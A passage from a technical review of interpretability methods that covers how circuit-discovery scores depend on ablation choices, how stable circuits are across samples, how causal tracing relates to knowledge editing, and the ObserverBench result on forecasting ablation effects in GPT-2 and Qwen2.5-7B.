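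A circuit's score also depends on whether the average over prompts is taken before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes are largely benign, because they occur where the model's own effect is small.

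Which of two models ranks higher can depend on which number a benchmark takes from their faithfulness curves. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tests whether adversarial training, which makes a model robust to hostile inputs, also gives it smaller circuits. On the name task, the circuits of the robust model and the standard one reach 85% faithfulness at the same size. The robust model needs fewer edges close to full faithfulness, but the area under the whole curve favours the standard model, 0.87 to 0.60.

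Evaluators also have to decide which edges to keep when they test a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every edge that leaves a selected component. Keeping every such edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### How much circuits change with the sample

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first posted in October 2025, measures how much discovered circuits vary. The researchers searched for circuits on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

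For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and ran the search again on each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, resampling the old data lowered the overlap more than generating new data did, probably in part because a sample with repeats contains fewer distinct examples.

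Changing the settings had a larger effect. For Llama's instruction-tuned version, on a task about predicting a later year, switching from summing to taking medians and from mean ablation to counterfactual patching reduced the overlap to 0.086. The two circuits have 28 and 10 edges and share only three, yet each disagrees with the full model on about a fifth of inputs. On the name task, another pair of settings gave circuits of six and nine edges that share a single edge, an overlap of 0.071. Both of those circuits disagree with the model on 69% of inputs, so they were poor circuits to begin with, which makes their low overlap less alarming.

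Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When the researchers measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the typical edge's effect varied across inputs by about half its average. Attribution patching at least roughly doubled that relative variation. Better estimates help. EAP-IG weights all its steps equally, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight each step by how far the edge's value moves in it. Their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, at about the same faithfulness. They also found that differently worded sentences use different circuits. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap, so a single average circuit for the task may describe neither group.

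The search procedure also adds some variation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visits the heads within each layer changes.

For a benchmark, variation in a method's score matters more than variation in the edges it selects, and the edges can change without the score changing much. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words, rare words and bands in between. Each circuit worked about as well on the other bands as on its own, although the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) similarly found low overlap in edges between versions of a model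 that predicts proof steps, but the ordering of training conditions by circuit size stayed consistent across repeated searches.

### Scores built for one replacement and tested on another

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies a network that models motion vision in the fruit fly, with wiring taken from a map of the fly's neurons. The network has only 604 kinds of connection, so Dhawan could remove each one in turn, in ten trained copies, and measure the effect on two behaviours. The first is detecting motion in a drifting pattern, and the second is detecting reversed motion when the pattern's contrast keeps inverting. The three main replacements for the missing signal were zero, the connection's average signal on other stimuli, and its signal during the other behaviour (the counterfactual).

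Dhawan then estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching, using a separate version for each replacement. The table compares the estimates with the measurements. The correlations are rank correlations over all 604 connections, and AUROC measures how well the estimates separate the 20 most important connections from the rest.

| Estimate built for | Effect measured with | Correlation, drifting pattern | Correlation, inverting pattern | AUROC |
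|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 |
| Zero | Average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 |
| Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 |

For the average replacement, matching raises the mean correlation from 0.126 to 0.872. A simple example shows how a mismatch can lower the correlation this much. Suppose one connection always carries a signal of 10, while another carries 2 on this stimulus and 1 on average, and both add directly to the output. Zeroing the first lowers the output by 10, and zeroing the second lowers it by 2. Replacing each with its average instead lowers the output by 0 and 1, respectively, so the ranking reverses.

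The problem hardly shows up in AUROC, because the most important connections tend to score highly under any replacement, so a benchmark that reported only AUROC would not have revealed it.

Matching the estimate to the replacement used in the measurement can also decide which method wins. When Dhawan builds both methods for the average replacement, attribution patching beats integrated gradients on the drifting pattern by 0.884 to 0.565. If only integrated gradients had the matching version, it would win by 0.565 to 0.190. By AUROC, integrated gradients is slightly ahead when estimates and measurements both use zero (0.936 to 0.927), and attribution patching is ahead when both use averages (0.970 to 0.947). MIB may contain a similar mismatch, since it tests circuits with counterfactual patches, and attribution patching built on averages did much worse there on GPT-2's name task.

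Dhawan defends matching on the grounds that the intervention defines the question. Zeroing a connection measures the effect of silencing it, while replacing its signal with an average measures the effect of removing its information about the stimulus. An estimate of one effect isn't wrong just because it differs from the other. Miller and colleagues make the same point about language models. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the prediction that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take that prediction for granted and want to know how the model picks the name.

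This defence works well for attribution patching, where matching just means estimating the effect that the benchmark measures, without using any of the measured outcomes. It is weaker for methods that train on the scoring intervention, such as uniform gradient sampling and MAttr, because they can adjust a circuit until that intervention gives a good result. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison, each method did best on the kind of patch it had trained with, which suggests that this advantage can determine which method ranks highest. Training for a declared question is still legitimate, but the resulting rank holds only for that question.

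### Damage from any disturbance of the same size

Ablating a component also disturbs the network, regardless of what the component was doing. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tried to separate this disturbance from the loss of the component's content. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, another kind of sequence-processing layer. Replacing a block's output with its average is the same as adding a vector equal to the average minus the actual output. For their control, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. If the vector is (3, 0, −4), the control might be (−4, 3, 0). The control has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is no longer related to what the block computed.

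In the smallest MambaVision, tested on 50,000 images, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. The shuffled control lowered it by 1.29 points. Across all 12 blocks, the accuracy drops from ablation and from the shuffled control had a rank correlation of 0.83 and nearly identical averages. So the usual ranking of blocks by ablation mostly shows where the network is fragile.

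The control does detect content in two classifiers without Mamba blocks, where some real ablations did 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than the shuffled ones. Single blocks matter little in MambaVision, which explains part of the contrast. Relative to the damage from ablation, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy are about as large as those in one of the two classifiers.

MambaVision's blocks are not interchangeable. Removing all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, while shuffled disturbances to all six lowered it by at most 7.8 points. Single ablations understate the blocks' combined effect, as they do with the backup name movers in GPT-2.

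The result also depends on the output measure. Intervening on the last attention block did more damage than its control when Kousar and Zia measured accuracy, but less when they measured the log-probability of the right class. The right class's rank among all 1,000 classes was about the same for the block and its control, so they interpret the differences in log-probability as changes in the model's confidence.

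### What better practice would have caught

Researchers should state the intervention precisely. The term "mean ablation" is too vague because it doesn't specify which stimuli supply the averages. When Dhawan also tried replacing each signal with its average on the very stimulus being tested, a search found circuits with a median of 4.5 connections that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of them contained any path from the eye to the output. The others could still appear to work because the averages already carried information about the network's response to that stimulus. Readers could have spotted this if they had been told which stimuli supplied the averages, just as stating the replacement would have exposed the mismatch in the Tracr comparison. Joshi and colleagues make a similar but more general request, asking researchers to name both the quantity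 they want to estimate and the class of interventions that defines it.

Random controls of equal size would have shown that the ranking of blocks in MambaVision was misleading. Such controls can also support a finding. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a median accuracy of 0.52 on the name task after cutting a circuit's edges and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for telling living things from objects were 86 to 94 points more faithful than random circuits of the same size. These controls match the number of edges but not the size of the disturbance, and a random edge may carry very little, so they are a weaker test than Kousar and Zia's. A single random draw is also not enough. In one of the comparison classifiers, a block's estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 with ten.

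Intervals from resampled data would show whether a small lead exceeds the variation between samples. Some gains in the 2025 shared task were tiny and are hard to interpret without that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8, though the average in its own experiments does not meet that threshold. An interval reflects only the variation that researchers resample, so it would not have revealed the mismatch in *FlyHack*, where repeated measurements agreed closely.

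Repeating an experiment with a second kind of intervention can show whether its result depends on the first. *Circuit Condensation* found circuits with counterfactual patches, and two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 under mean ablation, although a third still scored 0.92. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons tied to a domain, such as physics or language, hurts performance in that domain more than removing neurons tied to other domains does. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the direction of this effect held under counterfactual, zero and mean ablation, though its size varied.

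The equivalent for a leaderboard would be to keep each submitted circuit fixed and rescore it with a replacement that its developers had not used. If the order of the methods changed, the leaderboard should show both rankings and name the intervention used for each.

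## Whether better predictions lead to better interventions

People often predict the effects of interventions to help them choose one, for example when deciding which heads to ablate or which weights to rewrite. Using the most accurate method to choose has worked in some experiments. In others, more accurate predictions, or knowing where the model stores a fact, made almost no difference to how well the chosen intervention worked.

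### Edits chosen from forecasts

Shah and colleagues also used COAR's scores, which forecast how much ablating each component will lower the output on a given input, to edit image classifiers. To make a classifier worse at one class and leave the others alone, they compare each component's scores on some images of that class (the targets) with its scores on other images (the references):

t = (average score on targets − average score on references) / standard error of the difference

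They then ablate the components with the highest t. To improve the model on the targets instead, they ablate those with the lowest. The standard error grows when a component's score varies from image to image, so the rule favours components with a consistent effect over ones whose effect is large on average but inconsistent.

Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters this way cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% but left its overall accuracy about the same. Other edits fixed weaknesses.

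| Aim of the edit | Filters ablated | Accuracy on targets before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forget chain-link fences | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Help the worst-served group in a set of bird photos | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Help the worst-served group in a set of faces | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted blue square that triggers the answer "airplane" | 25 | 37% | 84% |

The edit for faces lowered overall test accuracy by 5%, but the others lowered it little or not at all. These results suggest that the scores are useful, which is what Shah and colleagues wanted to find out. They don't recommend ablation as the best way to edit a model.

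COAR has an advantage here because it predicts the effects of ablations, and the edits are ablations. However, successful edits don't show that more accurate predictions lead to better edits. Testing this would require choosing edits with less accurate predictions too, such as those from leave-one-out, and comparing the results.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Earlier work tried to use one operation to guide another. ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by rewriting some of the weights in one feedforward block. They chose the block with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores internal values a few layers at a time to find the ones that bring the answer back.

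Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where that fact has a larger tracing effect, as it should if tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and edited each one at nine layers. The layer number alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

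ROME's average edit scored above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer number explained 58.5% of the variation in edit scores on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. That task has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

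Makelov and colleagues use their work on misleading patches to explain why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. ROME adds a product of two vectors, abᵀ, to a block's weight matrix W. For an activation x, this changes the block's output by (b·x) a, which is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on x. Patching along a single direction, as DAS does, produces a change of the same form. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL are approximately equivalent to a close variant of such a patch over a wide range of middle layers. This kind of patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the network normally leaves unused, so they expect suitable edits to exist in most feedforward blocks along the way, whether or not those blocks store the fact.

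If edits can succeed almost anywhere, their success is also poor evidence of where something is stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model and chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads from which probes could read truthfulness most accurately. Steering at these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative, while steering at random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as finetuning without any restriction to particular heads. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random and found five that worked as well, none of which had stood out in the probing.

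### Replies to the negative result

Later studies of causal tracing disagree about how useful it is. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can change which layer tracing identifies. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, three wordings pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the ones that tracing found but didn't match them exactly, so they chose their layers by trying them out. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also produced better edits. However, it compared average effects at a few layers and positions, whereas Hase and colleagues' negative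 result concerns individual facts.

Another reply is that tracing finds the wrong stage of the process. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the blocks that look up a fact from the later components that extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to find the extracting components. Editing those components can change the answer but leave the old fact in the hidden vectors, so a different question may still bring it out.

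Guo and colleagues tested this by changing which sport three models associated with certain athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then finetuned only the feedforward blocks in those layers. On multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, these models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would come back. Up to 63% of that other half came back after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. The advantage of editing the lookup stage was much smaller when they changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, such as basketball, rather than of selected athletes.

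Their results support Hase and colleagues on causal tracing, since edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. But the results also suggest that a different kind of localisation helps, at least when a successful edit is one that makes the old fact hard to recover.

Researchers rarely know where a model stores a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained two models on the personal details of invented people, restricting the training on each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for removing such details, which did little better than chance at targeting the right weights (the best AUROC was 0.515). When they gave the true locations to a very simple removal method, it erased email addresses slightly better than the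 best existing method, and fewer addresses came back after further training. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well. Knowing the correct location can therefore help, but ordinary training may not confine a fact to such a clearly defined set of weights.

### ObserverBench's test on GPT-2

Tracing restores activations, whereas editing rewrites weights, which may explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, September 2026) removes this difference. In its effect-prediction tasks, the forecasts and the actions both concern ablations of the same attention heads.

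The task for GPT-2 small is indirect object identification, and the 13 heads are the three name movers, their eight backups and the two negative name movers. Erramilli calls a set of heads that he ablates together a mask. For prompt i and mask m, the effect Yᵢ(m) is the drop in the logit difference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the average effect of 160 masks on a set of training prompts. These are the calibration measurements.
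2. Fit a regression that forecasts the average effect of any other mask.
3. Set a target effect t of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 logits. From a pool of 32 unseen masks, pick the one whose forecast is closest to t.
4. Apply that mask to every test prompt and average the distance between the actual effect and the target.

The result of step 4 is the action loss, and lower is better. Erramilli repeats this for ten pools and all three targets. He also measures every candidate mask's true average effect to score the forecasts separately.

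He compared four regressions. The simplest adds up a separate effect for each head. Another uses only the number of ablated heads in each group, and the remaining two add interactions between groups. Including the interactions between all three pairs of groups reduced the average forecast error from 0.486 logits for the simplest regression to 0.395, a 19% improvement that held in all ten pools. Including only the interaction between name movers and negative name movers, which also mattered most in Erramilli's earlier *Mechanistic Tomography*, produced nearly all of this improvement.

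The action loss barely moved. It was 1.016 with the simplest regression and 1.015 with all the pairs.

### Why the better forecast didn't help

The regressions forecast a mask's average effect, but the action loss depends on what happens on each prompt. Write μ(m) for the average effect of mask m. Then

action loss = average of |Yᵢ(m) − t| = |μ(m) − t| + penalty

The penalty is the loss minus the distance between the average effect and the target. It can't be negative, because effects above and below the target partly cancel in the average but not in the loss.

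Suppose the target is 1 and there are two masks to choose from. The steady mask lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. The erratic mask lowers it by 0 on half of the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, so a forecaster who knew only the averages, even perfectly, would have no reason to prefer either mask. But the steady mask has a loss of 0, while the erratic mask misses the target by 1 on every prompt and has a loss of 1, all of it from the penalty for variation across prompts.

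The penalty depends on the target as well as the mask. With a target of 2, the erratic mask would miss by 2 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the rest, for an average loss of 1, the same as the steady mask's. Variation adds to the loss only when some effects fall short of the target and others overshoot it.

The table splits the loss of the masks that each regression picked.

| What the regression includes | Forecast error | Distance of average from target | Penalty for variation | Action loss |
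|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each head separately | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.525 | 1.016 |
| Number of heads in each group | 0.473 | 0.348 | 0.692 | 1.040 |
| Same, plus name movers × negative name movers | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.670 | 1.026 |
| Same, plus all three pairs | 0.395 | 0.350 | 0.665 | 1.015 |

Masks chosen with the regression that included all the pairs had average effects 0.14 closer to the target than masks chosen with the simplest regression. But their effects also varied more between prompts, which roughly cancelled out the improvement in the averages.

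More accurate averages would not have solved the problem. Choosing masks by the true average effects on the test prompts gives a loss of 0.927, compared with 0.749 when choosing by each mask's true loss. It finds the best mask in only 3 of 30 cases.

### Forecasting the loss itself

Erramilli's remedy uses the same calibration measurements but fits the regression to the loss at the chosen target instead of to the average effect. When he tried this on new sentence templates, the action loss fell by 22.6%. But two of his checks failed. GPT-2 got the name right on only 86.7% of the prompts, below the 90% he had required, and doing nothing would have worked better than the masks he chose.

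Doing nothing has zero effect on every prompt, so its loss equals the target. Its average loss over the two targets in this test, 0.5 and 1, is therefore 0.75. The masks chosen by forecasting the loss did worse, with a loss of 0.833.

For the main test, Erramilli returned to the usual templates, where GPT-2 was right 97.7% of the time, and included doing nothing as an option. With a target of 1, choosing masks by their forecast loss gave an action loss of 0.891, 18.5% lower than the 1.093 from choosing them by their forecast average effect. The masks chosen by forecast loss had average effects further from the target (0.397 away instead of 0.286) but a smaller penalty (0.494 instead of 0.807).

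He later ran the other two targets on the same prompts. The losses for choosing by average effect at 0.5 and 1.5 can be calculated from the percentage gains he reports.

| Target | Choosing by forecast loss | Choosing by forecast average effect | Doing nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Forecasting the loss leads to better results than forecasting the average effect at every target. At a target of 0.5, however, both lead to worse results than leaving the model alone, and at 1.0 forecasting the average effect still does. A benchmark that compared only the two forecasting methods would not have shown this.

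Since doing nothing was one of the options, the forecasts must have made some masks look better than they were. Picking the lowest of 31 forecasts probably contributes, because it favours masks whose loss the regression happens to underestimate. The problem is clear in one of Erramilli's comparison methods, which forecasts the distance between a mask's average effect and the target. A distance can't be negative, but the forecast for the chosen mask was negative in 44 of 48 pools at each of the two smaller targets.

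Interactions between heads mattered less than the choice of what to forecast. In the test with new templates, a regression on the loss that included every pair of heads was not reliably better at choosing an action than one without interactions, even though the interaction terms had clearly improved forecasts of average effects.

### The same test on Qwen2.5-7B

Erramilli repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with a task in which the model sees pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and must later continue "B" with "blue". He selected eight heads that support this copying and measured all 256 combinations, using half for fitting and half for testing. Including pairs of heads cut the forecast error from 0.121 to 0.040, a much larger improvement than in GPT-2.

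Forecasting the loss gave an action loss of 0.870, compared with 0.955 for forecasting the average effect, a reduction of 8.9%. Doing nothing gave 1.727, so intervening was clearly worthwhile here. The gain came from the two smaller targets, and the two methods tied at the largest. The Qwen task supports forecasting the loss, but it doesn't test whether the large improvement from adding pairs of heads would have led to better choices, because all the regressions that chose actions included the pairs.

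These results come from a single author and are narrow, covering two models, two simple tasks and a few heads he selected in advance, with ablation as the only type of action. He discloses that he chose the target of 1 for the main GPT-2 test because a pilot had favoured his method there. The advantage over doing nothing at that target is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.196. For Qwen, he kept only prompts on which the model already ranked the right word above the two wrong ones by a clear margin. On unfiltered prompts, the model ranked the right word first only 24% of the time.

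The decision is also artificial, because few people need to lower a logit difference by exactly one. Someone who wanted the largest average drop would need only the average effects, and perfect forecasts of those would always lead to the best choice. Forecast error and action loss differ here because the goal is to hit a target on every prompt. Real edits often have a similar aim, though, since an edit that removes a fact from half of the prompts and damages the model on the rest isn't a success, whatever its average effect.

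### What a benchmark should score

Erramilli concludes that a benchmark should score the quantity the user needs. It should fix the available actions and the loss in advance, then report both the forecast error and the quality of the resulting choices. He cites engineers who found in 2003 that the size of the errors in internet traffic estimates was not a good indicator of how well routing based on those estimates would perform. Orgad and colleagues apply a similar standard to interpretability as a whole.

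The opposing view is that one decision is too narrow a test of understanding. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Hase and colleagues also defend causal tracing as a source of knowledge, despite their own results. The method helped show that feedforward blocks matter at the last word of the subject, and they think it answers a different question from where to edit.

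The GPT-2 results give this view some support. A regression fitted to the loss at a target of 1 must be refitted for a target of 1.5, whereas one forecast of average effects can serve for any target, though imperfectly. The regression on the loss is also a worse explanation, because its coefficients mix how far a mask moves the average with how much its effect varies, so we can learn little from them about how the heads work together.

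But the average effect isn't a good measure of general understanding either. If an ablation lowers a logit by two on one prompt and has no effect on another, an explanation of the circuit should account for the difference. Erramilli's decision task exposed such differences between prompts, which forecasts of average effects leave out. Researchers should want to know about them even if they have no interest in choosing an ablation.

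Scoring forecasts prompt by prompt would partly satisfy both sides. A researcher could use accurate forecasts for individual prompts to calculate the average effect, the variation and the loss at any target. COAR already makes a separate forecast for each input. Errors in prompt-level forecasts would carry over into the estimated loss, so a user with a single fixed decision might still do better by forecasting the loss directly. ObserverBench could settle this by adding prompt-level forecasts to its comparison and giving every method the same number of calibration measurements.
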